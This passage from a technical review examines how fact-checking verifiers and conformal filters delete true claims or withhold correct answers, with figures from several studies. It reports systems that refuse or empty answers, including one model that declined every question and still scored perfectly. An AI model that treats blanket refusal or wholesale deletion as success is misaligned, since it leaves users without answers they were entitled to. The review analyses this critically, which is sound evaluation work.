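o1 accepted about 86% of the debatable statements with instructions alone and 60% with the worked examples. MiniCheck accepted 56%. The researchers could not agree on a right answer for these statements, so the percentages don't measure error. Still, a developer can change the verdict on about a quarter of borderline claims by adding examples to a prompt. The biggest gap is in the numbers row, although it covers only 16 pairs. With instructions alone, o1 accepted all of them, while MiniCheck accepted five.

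Verifiers can also struggle with clear claims that require several steps of reasoning. On two benchmarks of such claims, CoverBench and Hover, MiniCheck scored at least ten points lower than o1 with examples. Seo and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 25,200 artificial multi-step claims in addition to ordinary training data. Its score rose from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover. These F1 scores combine false rejections and false acceptances, so they don't show how many more true claims the trained model would accept.

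### True facts that the verifier doesn't recognise

A verifier can also reject a true statement because it has never come across the fact. The clearest evidence comes from *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues' test of reference checkers, in which twelve language models judged references from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine references, and DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 70%. Most of these genuine references were to machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023.

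Most models wrongly flagged genuine references much more often when the papers were newer. GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of 300 genuine references from 2024 and 2025, up from 41%. Eight of the twelve models, including GPT-5.1, flagged between 60% and 89% of these references. Many of the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, and the models seem to have treated unfamiliar papers as fake.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the most recent training data, stayed at 12% and 7%. They may be better at recognising the limits of their knowledge, or these papers may have been in their training data. Kim and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two explanations but regard the result as preliminary.

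Verifiers wrongly flag obscure papers as well as new ones. An audit of the benchmark found 27 references that its makers had wrongly labelled as fabricated. Sonnet flagged 19 of these real papers and Opus flagged 8.

Looking references up can make false flags more common. When Kim and colleagues gave Sonnet a lookup tool, its rate of false flags rose from 13% to 43%. Models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. In the previous section, that rule wrongly flagged most genuine references. Databases can also be slow to add recent papers.

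Rewording the prompt shifted a model's rate of false flags by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. *HALLMARK* tests titles, authors and venues, not factual claims in general. A verifier might treat true claims about recent events the same way, especially if its documents are old, but *HALLMARK* doesn't test this.

### Longer answers in different words

The evidence on length comes from *SPECHOP* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026). An agent that answers a question through several web searches spends much of its time waiting for results, so *SPECHOP* has a faster model guess each result and lets the agent carry on. When the real result arrives, a verifier compares the two short answers. If they don't match, the system discards the work that relied on the guess.

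This verifier is a simple word-matching rule that accepts two answers as equivalent if they are identical or share enough words. By default, "enough" means that either 72% of the words are covered or the shared words make up at least 55% of all distinct words in the two answers.

Saberi and colleagues labelled 500 of the rule's decisions by hand, half of them acceptances and half rejections. Nearly all the acceptances were right, and the rule accepted 91% of the pairs that really matched. Among the 26 pairs with answers longer than 50 characters, it accepted only 35% of the matching ones.

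The reported rates imply that 20 of those 26 pairs matched and that the rule accepted seven of the 20. With so few cases, the true acceptance rate for matching pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The 26 pairs made up 5% of the sample but accounted for about half of all the false rejections.

Longer answers can be worded in more ways, and a word-matching scorer can't distinguish a paraphrase from a different fact. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) illustrates this with a question about European film directors. The scorer misses Federico Fellini if the answer calls him "Il Maestro", and it can miss Ryszard Bolesławski if the answer spells his name "Richard Boleslavsky". It can also mistake Ingmar Bergman's son for Ingmar Bergman, because the surname matches.

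Lowering the threshold brings limited gains. When Saberi and colleagues reduced the required word coverage from 72% to 50%, the share of matching pairs that the rule accepted rose from 91% to 93%, but the share of accepted pairs that actually matched fell from 99.6% to 97%. A verifier that compares meanings should do better on paraphrases, and this test does not show that such verifiers reject longer claims more often. The test also compares two short answers, which is easier than comparing a claim with a document.

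### Context lost when a system splits an answer

Splitting an answer into claims can make a true claim impossible for the verifier to confirm. Seo and colleagues found the statement "This is not considered overpopulation" in existing benchmarks.

Suppose an answer about a nature reserve gives its population as 12 deer per square kilometre, and the next sentence claims that "this" is not overpopulation. In the full answer, "this" clearly refers to the deer density. On its own, the claim contains few useful search terms besides "overpopulation", so the results may be about crowded cities. The verifier finds nothing about deer and returns "not enough evidence", and a rule that requires support deletes the claim. If one of the passages describes a city as overpopulated, the verifier may even judge the claim "refuted", and then a rule that deletes only contradicted claims removes it too.

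With the missing information restored, the claim would read: "A density of 12 deer per square kilometre in the reserve is not considered overpopulation." Ardestani and colleagues use a language model to replace pronouns in this way. If the model wrongly replaces "this" with the number of visitors, the result is a claim that was not in the original answer. Missing conditions cause similar problems, as in the earlier John Smith example.

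Statements that depend on their context are common. Before their main test, Seo and colleagues had a language model read each statement without its document and remove any that it found ambiguous or unverifiable. The model removed about 42% of the examples. In samples of 100 statements per benchmark, it removed between 6 and 85. These figures overstate how common context-dependent statements are, because the filter was deliberately cautious and also removed opinions.

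### Causes and remedies

In this table, "a looser rule" means the contradiction-only rule unless the entry names another change. Its drawback is that the verifier accepts more false claims.

| Cause of false rejection | Claims it hits | Would better retrieval help? | Would a better verifier help? | Would a looser rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document confirms the claim | True details that the collection lacks | Only if it adds documents | No | Yes |
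| The search misses the right passage | Claims whose evidence sits among many similar passages | Yes | No | Yes |
| The passage states the fact in another form | Doses in other units, general claims, facts spread over several passages | Sometimes, if a more direct passage exists | Yes | Partly: it can't save a claim that the verifier wrongly refutes |
| The claim is ambiguous | Nicknames, incomplete names, vague words, rounded numbers | Sometimes, if another document fills the gap | Only after someone decides what counts as support | Usually |
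| The verifier doesn't recognise the fact | Recent or obscure facts | Yes, if absence from one database doesn't count as proof | Yes, but newer training data also goes out of date | Yes, if the verifier can answer "unknown" |
| The wording differs | Longer answers, under a word-matching rule | No | Yes, if it compares meanings | Slightly, by lowering the word threshold |
| Splitting removed the context | Claims with pronouns or missing conditions | Not until the claim is repaired | Not until the claim is repaired | Partly: the verifier may misread the claim and refute it |

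## Experiments that delete claims under a statistical guarantee

Conformal filtering lets a developer choose an acceptable error rate, then uses labelled examples to work out how strict the filter must be. With the checks described so far, the developer sets the strictness first and finds out afterwards how many errors get through. Mohri and Hashimoto applied conformal filtering to language models' answers in 2024, and later experiments have measured how much correct content it removes.

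### Setting the cut-off

The method needs a score for every claim, with higher scores for claims that are more likely to be true, and a set of calibration answers in which someone has labelled each claim true or false. For each calibration answer, a program finds the lowest threshold above which every claim is true, which is the score of the highest-scoring false claim. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible threshold, because nothing has to be deleted.

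The program then sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses one of them as the cut-off for all new answers. With n calibration answers and an error rate of α, it picks the k-th smallest, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 calibration answers and an error rate of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest threshold. For an error rate of 5%, k is 19 and the cut-off is the largest threshold. For any rate below 5%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 thresholds, so the system would have to delete everything. An error rate of 1% needs at least 99 calibration answers.

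Suppose the 18th threshold is 0.88 and the 19th is 0.99, and the new answer is the draft about Ilse Marten. The filter keeps only claims that score above the cut-off:

| Claim | True? | Score | 10% error rate (cut-off 0.88) | 5% error rate (cut-off 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | Yes | 0.98 | Kept | Deleted |
| She was born in Aarhus | Yes | 0.93 | Kept | Deleted |
| She studied in Copenhagen | Yes | 0.90 | Kept | Deleted |
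| She led an expedition to Greenland | Yes | 0.85 | Deleted | Deleted |
| She died in 1960 | No | 0.60 | Deleted | Deleted |
| She taught in Odense | Yes | 0.30 | Deleted | Deleted |

At 10%, the filter removes the wrong date and two true claims. At 5%, it removes every claim, because one of the 19 calibration answers contained a false claim with a score of 0.99.

The new answer also has its own threshold, which is unknown without labels. If the answer comes from the same source as the 19 calibration answers, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case every claim above the cut-off is true.

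This argument uses only the ranking, so the guarantee would hold even if the scores were random numbers. A poor scorer raises the cut-off, which makes the filter delete more true claims.

The cut-off also depends on how accurate the drafts are. If 18 of the 19 calibration answers contain no false claims, the cut-off for a 10% error rate falls to the bottom of the scale and the filter deletes nothing. As drafts become more accurate, a fixed verifier deletes more correct claims for each error it removes, but a conformal cut-off becomes less strict. Once enough drafts are error-free to meet the target without filtering, the filter stops deleting correct claims.

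### What the guarantee covers

For a 10% error rate, the method guarantees that at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claim, on average over new questions and calibration sets drawn from the same distribution. If no two thresholds are equal, this average is also at most 90% plus 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration answers. With 19 calibration answers, the upper limit is 95%.

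The guarantee holds only on average, so the method can do well on some kinds of question and badly on others. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, applied a single cut-off to medical answers, with a target of 80% containing no false claim after filtering. They grouped the answers by warning signs in the text, such as length, lists, numbers and words like "always". After filtering, 84% of the answers with the fewest signs contained no false claim, compared with 73% of those with the most.

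The guarantee also holds only on average across calibration sets, and a developer usually has just one. Mohri and Hashimoto split their 50 labelled answers in half 1,000 times, setting the cut-off on one half and testing it on the other. The share of error-free answers was close to the target on average, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers.

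"False" in the guarantee means whatever the labellers count as false. Mohri and Hashimoto grouped unverifiable claims with false ones, so their filter learned to remove both, much as a support-required rule does.

The proof depends on counting an empty answer as factual, because every answer must pass at some sufficiently strict threshold, and only deleting every claim guarantees that. The filter removed every claim from GPT-4's biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, leaving only advice to use a search engine. The method's measure scores that answer the same as a complete and correct biography.

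### The original retention figures

Mohri and Hashimoto tested 50 prompts from each of three sets: biographies, questions that people had typed into Google, and competition mathematics problems. GPT-4 answered from memory. To score a claim, they generated five more answers to the same prompt and counted how many supported it. Their framework also allows a system to make a claim less specific, but in these experiments they only deleted claims.

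The biographies lost about half their claims, but the other two sets lost far less. On the Google questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of entirely correct answers by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 75%. On the mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only about 10% of the claims. About three quarters of those drafts were already free of errors, compared with a quarter of the biographies, so the filter had fewer errors to remove.

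These figures are mainly of historical interest, because current models write much better drafts than the GPT-4 of early 2024. They also count true and false deleted claims together, so they don't show how many true claims the filter kept.

### Measures that expose emptied answers

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues published a much larger test, designed partly to find out how often the filter leaves nothing useful. They gave the model that wrote each answer a reference text and told it to use nothing else. The prompts came from three sets:

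- Biographies of 601 people, with each person's Wikipedia page as the reference. A subset covers 198 less well-known people.
- Competition mathematics problems, with background knowledge written by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the reference. Most tests used 1,050 of the 12,446 problems.
- Questions typed into Google, with a long answer from the dataset as the reference and a short answer as the solution. Most tests used 1,000 of about 10,000 questions.

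The experiments used 13 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Some of these models wrote answers, and many scored each claim by how likely it was to be true. Other scorers were small entailment models that compared each claim with the whole reference or with one sentence at a time. GPT-5-nano split the answers into claims, labelled them and merged the claims that were kept back into prose.

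The usual success measure, which they call empirical factuality, is the share of answers with no false claim left. They added several measures that an empty answer can't satisfy:

- Non-empty rate: the share of answers with at least one claim left.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality: the share of non-empty answers with no false claim.
- Sufficient correctness: the share of answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question.
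- Conditional sufficient correctness: the same share, counted only among answers that contained enough before filtering.

Suppose a filter deletes every claim from 60 of 100 answers, and 30 of the remaining 40 contain no false claim. Empirical factuality is 90%, because the 60 empty answers count as successes. The non-empty rate is 40%, and 75% of the non-empty answers contain no false claim. If 70 of the original answers contained enough information and 28 still do after filtering, sufficient correctness is 28% and conditional sufficient correctness is 28/70, or 40%.

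The conditional measure is the most useful of these for judging a filter because it excludes drafts that were inadequate from the start. It can never be lower than the unconditional measure, because both divide the same number of answers and the conditional one divides by a smaller total. Chen and colleagues found that it always matched or exceeded the unconditional measure, but this doesn't show that filtering largely preserves useful content, as they took it to for the Llama models. In the example, the conditional measure is 12 points higher even though the filter ruined 60% of the adequate drafts.

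### High targets

As the target rose, every scorer kept fewer of the true claims, and more answers came back empty. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method has little practical use at high factuality levels. Their charts have no printed values, but Noh and colleagues give figures for the same basic method. At a 90% target, it kept 2% of the claims in medical answers and 1% of those in biographies. Their scorer had no reference text, so these losses are probably larger than those in the March 2026 test. In that test, scorers given the reference kept more claims and left fewer answers empty, most of all at high targets.

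The losses are notable because Chen and colleagues assumed a perfect search step. Every question came with a reference that contained the answer or was enough to work it out, so evidence coverage was close to complete. A real product would have further losses from failed searches and missing documents, which the tests leave out.

Some of the loss may come from the labels. GPT-5-nano had to label a claim false if the reference contradicted it, didn't support it well or left it ambiguous. On 200 claims from the biographies, its labels agreed with those of two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The model was therefore as consistent as a person, but about a quarter of its labels are open to dispute.

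Conformal filtering is especially sensitive to such disputes. If the labeller wrongly marks an obviously true claim as false, that claim will probably have a high score, which becomes that answer's threshold. At a 95% target, such mistakes in little more than 5% of the calibration answers can push the cut-off to the top of the scale. A better scorer would make this worse, because it would give those true claims even higher scores.

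### Calibration data from a different source

The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the calibration answers. To test this, Chen and colleagues set the cut-off once using the labelled GPT-4 answers from 2024 and once using the test model's answers to 50 prompts.

With the GPT-4 answers, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest in mathematics. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, some entailment scorers stayed on target, but they kept far fewer true claims. With a Llama model, the same scorers did worse. People labelled one calibration set and GPT-5-nano labelled the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model. A developer who switches models could easily change the labeller too.

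Noh and colleagues measured a similar problem. They set the cut-offs for their method, described below, on medical answers with few signs of error, then tested it on answers with more such signs. The target was 90%, but between 82% and 88% of the answers in their three risk groups were free of false claims.

They then resampled the calibration answers to resemble the new ones, which raised those figures to between 89% and 94%. After this correction, the share of claims kept fell from 55% to 27% in the medium-risk group and from 57% to 35% in the low-risk group, although they describe retention as comparable. Only the high-risk group kept about as much as before, going from 39% to 38%.

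### Planted false claims

Chen and colleagues also tested the filter against errors designed to look convincing. GPT-5-nano rewrote true claims as false ones and kept only the rewrites that it judged it might have produced by mistake. The researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with these rewrites and left the calibration answers unchanged.

The share of error-free answers fell sharply as the number of planted claims grew. In mathematics, replacing 10% of the claims was enough to cause a rapid drop. Setting a very high target could reverse some of this decline, but only by deleting many more true claims.

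Much of this drop is expected because the target allows no errors, so one missed claim makes the whole answer fail.

A developer who expects such errors can plant false claims in the calibration answers too. When the calibration and test answers contained the same proportion of planted claims, the filter met its target again, but many more answers were left empty. When the calibration answers contained too few planted claims, the filter still missed the target. Nobody knows in advance how many convincing errors a model will make, so the developer has to choose between risking the guarantee and deleting too much.

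### Larger scorers

Chen and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently reduce the loss, which suggests that weak scorers aren't its main cause. On biographies with a 90% target, larger Llama models kept more true claims, but larger SmolLM2 models showed no steady gain and larger Qwen3 models did worse. At a 95% target, the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) preserved useful answers as well as the 32-billion-parameter version on all three sets. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss wasn't consistently better than the 20-billion-parameter version.

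On biographies, a small entailment model matched or beat the language models, but in mathematics the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. An entailment model only has to find a biographical fact in the text, whereas a mathematical step may need working out.

Asking a language model for a number worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging five responses also helped. Asking it to reason step by step or to highlight the evidence did not reliably help.

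These results give little reason to expect that a larger scorer alone will remove the loss. They don't rule it out, because the scorers were open models released by 2025, and much stronger models exist now. But a larger scorer can't correct disputed labels, and a small model may score a claim well enough when the reference already states the fact.

Using a better model to write the answers could help more, because a conformal cut-off becomes less strict when the drafts contain fewer errors. Giving the model reference texts has a similar effect. For the less well-known people, Qwen3-4B with a reference wrote biographies about as adequate as those of two far larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

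### Using the retrieved documents for the score

*Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes Conformal-RAG, the system with the largest reported gain. It uses retrieved documents both to write the answer and to score it. GPT-4o writes an answer from the documents and splits it into claims. For each claim and document, the program multiplies the claim's similarity to the document by the document's similarity to the question. The claim's score is the highest of these products.

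Conformal-RAG and the comparison method both met an 85% target on biographies. Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of the claims, while the comparison method, which used the model's own confidence without documents, removed 86.8%.

The better score is probably only part of the reason. Feng and colleagues note that answers written from documents contained fewer errors in the first place, so at lower targets the system could keep essentially all claims. That result depends on the search step finding good documents, which is easier for people with a Wikipedia page than for many other subjects.

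The score also measures similarity rather than truth, so it may not reliably separate a wrong detail from a right one. "Marten died in 1960" is almost as similar to her dictionary entry as "Marten died in 1958". The filter can also delete true claims that have little to do with the question. One answer, about how soon someone could take Tylenol after a cocktail, correctly said that no exact waiting time was specified for alcohol to leave the body. That claim scored 0.231, below the 0.257 cut-off for a 75% target, so the filter deleted it. Feng and colleagues count this as an advantage, and a reader might agree, but a measure of retention would record it as a loss.

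### Separate cut-offs and combined scores

Another way to keep more claims is to set a separate cut-off for each question. In 2024, John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed calculating it from features of the question and answer. They also proposed letting the error rate vary, so that a difficult question can get a fuller answer in exchange for a weaker guarantee.

Feng and colleagues consider the calculation close to impractical because the system must solve a new optimisation problem for every answer. Conformal-RAG can instead sort the calibration answers into groups, such as medical topics, and set one cut-off per group. The guarantee then holds within each group, as long as the system knows which group a new question belongs to.

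Noh and colleagues also set one cut-off per group, but they apply it to a running product of probabilities. Their method ranks an answer's claims from most to least likely to be true and multiplies their probabilities in that order. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73. With a cut-off of 0.90, the filter keeps the first three claims. The product estimates the chance that all the kept claims are true, which is what the guarantee covers. In the basic method, an answer's threshold depends only on the score of one false claim. In this method, it also depends on the claims ranked above that one.

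The probabilities are a weighted average of ratings by three language models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. These models saw the question and the claim but no documents. For each dataset, the researchers used 1,500 labelled answers to set up the method and 500 to test it. This table gives the share of all claims that each method kept:

| Answers | Target | One cut-off for all (Mohri and Hashimoto) | Cut-off per question (Cherian and colleagues) | Running product and three models (Noh and colleagues) |
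|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical | 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical | 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies | 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies | 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies | 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

All three methods came within about two points of each target. The newer two kept many claims that the oldest deleted, but at a 95% target even the best kept only 30% of the claims in medical answers and 13% of those in biographies. On a third dataset, for which experts wrote the questions and labelled the answers, the newest method kept 45% of the claims at an 80% target and 10% at 95%. The other two never reached 95% on that dataset.

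The drafts help explain why the biographies fared worse. After a much looser filter that kept 97% of the claims in both sets, 56% of the medical answers had no false claims, compared with only 12% of the biographies. The biographies were also longer, with about 27 claims each, compared with 17 for the medical answers. GPT-3.5, now an old model, wrote both sets of answers, so drafts from current models should lose fewer claims.

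The basic method's results are far worse here than in 2024, when it kept about half the claims in biographies at an 80% target. Longer answers from a weaker model may explain some of the difference, but the scoring may explain more. Each claim's score is the number of extra answers that support it. With only a few extra answers, there are few possible scores, so some false claims will tie with the best true ones. If that happens in more than 20% of calibration answers, an 80% target raises the cut-off to the top of the scale. Mohri and Hashimoto used a second score to break such ties.

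A further test separates the effect of the new rule from that of the three models by giving every method the same simple score, based on extra answers to each question. For the riskiest medical answers at a 90% target, the basic method kept 1% of the claims, the per-question method 22% and the running-product method 36%. Adding the three models' ratings raised the running-product method's share only to 41%. At least in this group, most of the gain came from how the method sets its cut-off rather than from better judgements about the claims.

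Letting the error rate vary was less successful. On biographies, Cherian and colleagues' method kept 26% of the claims this way, but only 72% of the answers had no false claims. The running-product method kept 28% of the claims, and 90% of the answers had no false claims.

Separate cut-offs also need enough labelled answers in every group. When Noh and colleagues divided the data into 24 groups, the share of error-free answers was close to the target on average but varied widely between runs. Merging similar groups made the results steadier but weakened the guarantee for each individual group.

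### Filters for chains of reasoning

Deleting single claims causes a further problem in a mathematical solution, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the filter deletes the line that sets up an equation but keeps the line that solves it, the remaining claims may all be true, but the reader can't follow the solution.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter target, requiring each remaining step to follow from the question, accepted facts and earlier steps. GPT-4o first draws a graph of which steps depend on which. When the filter deletes a step, it also deletes every step that relies on it. Calibration works as before, except that it identifies the point at which the remaining chain first contains an error or a gap.

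Although this filter's requirement is stricter, it kept close to 80% of the claims on competition mathematics problems when 90% of solutions met the requirement, and nearly 90% when 85% did. At the 90% target, 64% of the error-free solutions still contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the basic method, so about a third counted as successes without it.

The high retention is again partly due to the drafts, which were GPT-4's solutions from Mohri and Hashimoto's test. About 72% were correct before filtering, so the filter had to fix only about 18 in every 100 to reach 90% correct.

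A coherent partial solution is also a better starting point for another attempt. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. With filters set to a 5% error rate, the model's own error rate fell from 28% to 10% when it started from coherent solutions, but only to 26% when it started from the basic method's solutions. With looser filters, set to a 15% error rate, the difference was smaller, at 14% compared with 19%.

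The method works only if the claims depend on one another. When the researchers tried to draw graphs of these dependencies for biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops, because a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their profession. GPT-4o also struggled to draw the graphs for long solutions with many steps.

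## How strict checks change accuracy in question answering

Many questions have a single short answer. If a verifier rejects that answer, the system must withhold it or try again, whereas a filter can delete one claim from a biography and keep the rest. The usual measure for short-answer questions is accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly. Whether a strict check appears to help depends largely on how the score treats withheld answers.

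### Scoring a withheld answer

Accuracy counts a withheld answer as a failure, even if the answer was right. A grading prompt in *Abstain-R1* (2026), for example, marks an explicit refusal to answer as incorrect. An error rate counts only wrong answers, so withholding a correct answer does not raise it.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, has two scores. An answer is truthful if it states nothing false, and informative if it helps to answer the question. The answer "I have no comment" is therefore truthful but uninformative.

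Suppose a system answers ten questions, all of which have answers, and gets seven right. A strict verifier then blocks two of the right answers and two of the wrong ones. Another system replies "I have no comment" every time.

| Score | No check | Strict check | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, withheld | 7, 3, 0 | 5, 1, 4 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 30% | 10% | 0% |
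| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 30% | 17% | – |
| Truthful | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Informative | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative | 70% | 50% | 0% |

The check lowers the system's accuracy by 20 points and raises its truthfulness by the same amount. The system that never answers has the lowest error rate and the highest truthfulness score.

The ranking of real systems can also reverse when answers must be informative as well as truthful. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for choosing each word of a model's output. With the ordinary method, 89% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, were truthful, but only 37% were both truthful and informative. With a method called DoLa, 79% were truthful and 53% were both. Truthfulness alone would favour the ordinary method, although more than half of its answers were truthful but uninformative.

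Blocking answers can never raise accuracy on questions that have answers. With p, r and d as before, but counting whole answers instead of claims, accuracy falls from p to p(1 − r). Forcing a revision can raise it. Let f be the share of caught wrong answers that the revision fixes, and s the share of wrongly rejected answers that it spoils. Then:

accuracy after revision = p(1 − rs) + (1 − p)df

With the good draft from earlier (p = 90%, r = 20%, d = 90%), the verifier sends back 18 right answers and nine wrong ones out of 100. Revision raises accuracy only if the share of these wrong answers it corrects is more than twice the share of these right answers it makes wrong. If it corrects half of the wrong answers and makes a tenth of the right ones wrong, accuracy rises from 90% to 92.7%.

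### Blocking free-text answers

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, measured the effect of each check by adding them one at a time. Their system ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and answered 300 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark based on Wikipedia. A hundred questions had answers in the system's documents, a hundred were about topics in the documents but had no answer there, and a hundred were about other subjects.

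The model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, received three retrieved passages and could decline to answer. A simple format check also turned malformed outputs into refusals. The researchers then added a search check, which withholds the answer if no passage is similar enough to the question, and an entailment check, which withholds the answer if the passages don't seem to imply it.

| Checks in use | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions on covered topics declined | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given |
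|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals and the format check | 75% | 77% | 29% |
| Search check added | 68% | 84% | 24% |
| Entailment check added | 61% | 87% | 24% |

The entailment check blocked seven correct answers and only about three wrong ones, so accuracy fell and the remaining answers were no more reliable. The odds calculation predicts this result for a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at similar rates. This verifier would score a correct answer above an incorrect one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With a three-billion-parameter model, the check blocked five correct answers and lowered the share of wrong answers from 37% to 35%.

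The verifier was weak. Simple rules turned each question and answer into a statement, which a small entailment model then checked. For 26–35% of answers, the rules fell back on a clumsy template. A larger verifier or better rewriting might work much better.

A stronger verifier would still need to check more than whether the retrieved passages support an answer. When the seven-billion-parameter model answered an unanswerable question on a covered topic, its answer matched words in the retrieved passages 22 times out of 23 (96%), the same rate as for its correct answers. For example, a model asked who designed a bridge's second span might name the designer of the first. That name is in the passage, so a check that only looks for it there will accept the wrong answer.

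Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested two ways of withholding answers, separately and together. One is an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The other is an automatic gate that averages three signals and blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45. The signals are how much three sampled answers agree, how stable the answer is when the question is reworded, and how many of the answer's words appear in the supplied text.

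With the instruction, with or without the gate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The gate alone blocked none of the ten, so the instruction caused these refusals. But the gate alone let through answers to seven of the ten questions whose sources disagreed, because the models consistently picked one side and repeated its wording.

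The combined system scored 96–98% on Hintsanen's accuracy measure, which counts a correct abstention as a correct answer. Of the 50 questions, 40 should have been declined, so a system that declined everything would have scored 80%, the same as the gate alone scored with GPT-4o-mini. In another test, Hintsanen took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, supplied no documents and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. GPT-4o declined all 100 and so got a perfect score.

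### Systems that revise, apologise or only label

Blocking an answer is only one response to a failed check, and papers often test it as part of a larger system. Filice, Haramaty and colleagues point out in *Generate but Verify* that many applications fall back on something else when an answer seems unfaithful to its sources, but that researchers have no consistent way to evaluate this. The published results for three medical and general question-answering systems show how hard it can be to isolate the verifier's effect.

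*VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for answering open-ended clinical questions. An eight-billion-parameter medical model selects relevant passages and can ask for more up to three times. A seven-billion-parameter model then drafts an answer, the medical model labels each claim as supported or unsupported, and the drafting model revises the unsupported claims. When the system reaches the revision limit, it returns its latest draft even if some claims are still unsupported, so it never withholds an answer.

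A test on 500 expert-written questions measured recall, the share of the reference answer that a response covers. For short answers, the 75th-percentile score (the level reached by the best quarter of responses) rose from 0.17 with the 7-billion-parameter model alone to 0.27 with the full system. For questions about why a given answer was wrong, it rose from 0.36 to 0.56, slightly above the 0.54 of a 32-billion-parameter medical model.

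A system with a strict verifier can give more complete answers than a model working from memory, but the full system also had retrieved documents, so these gains don't show whether the verifier helped. The competition allowed only three submissions, and Phasook and colleagues didn't enter a version that searched without checking. The check could have removed some correct content while the documents added more.

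*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can withhold answers. Llama 3.1 8B first answers from memory, and the system returns that answer if it passes an internal check. Otherwise, it searches trusted sources, then the open web, each time writing a new answer and scoring the answer's claims against the documents. If the last attempt also fails, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

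Another model compared the system's answers to 650 questions from five benchmarks with Llama's answers from memory. It rated the system's answers better on 50% to 84% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The 84% is for questions about who held a position at a given time, and it excludes 64 questions for which the system produced no answer because it had reached its search limit. As with VeReaFine, the comparison does not separate the effects of searching and checking.

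Haque and colleagues report neither accuracy nor the number of apologies, so the effect of withholding answers on accuracy is unknown. It could matter, because on FreshQA, a set of 150 questions about current events, they count 116 answers as correct denials but describe only 39% of the questions, or about 59, as having a false or unresolved premise. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and some of the other denials may have been refusals to answer questions that had answers.

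The system lost 65 comparisons. In about 30, the model's memory was already good enough that searching and checking added nothing, much as the theory predicts for accurate drafts. In about 12, the judge preferred a plain "No" to the system's correct but lengthy denial.

*Reason and Verify* (Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot, 2026) lists "explicit verification gates" among its contributions, but its system returns the same answer whatever the verifier finds. Llama 3 8B answers a biomedical question with "yes", "no" or sometimes "maybe" and writes an explanation, then GPT-4o labels each statement in the explanation. The system's accuracy of 89.1% on one benchmark and 73.0% on another therefore reflects its searching and reasoning, not the effect of a strict check.

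Khan and colleagues include a useful label for conclusions that are correct but unsupported by the cited documents. They count these as correct, whereas a rule that requires support would reject them. They compared human and automatic labels on only four examples, too few to estimate how often such conclusions occur.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Multiple-choice options can protect accuracy because a verifier that must choose one only needs to rank the right option first. If it gives the right option a support score of 0.45 and the other three less than 0.20, it will pick the right one. But it would block the same answer written as free text if the system required a score of 0.70.

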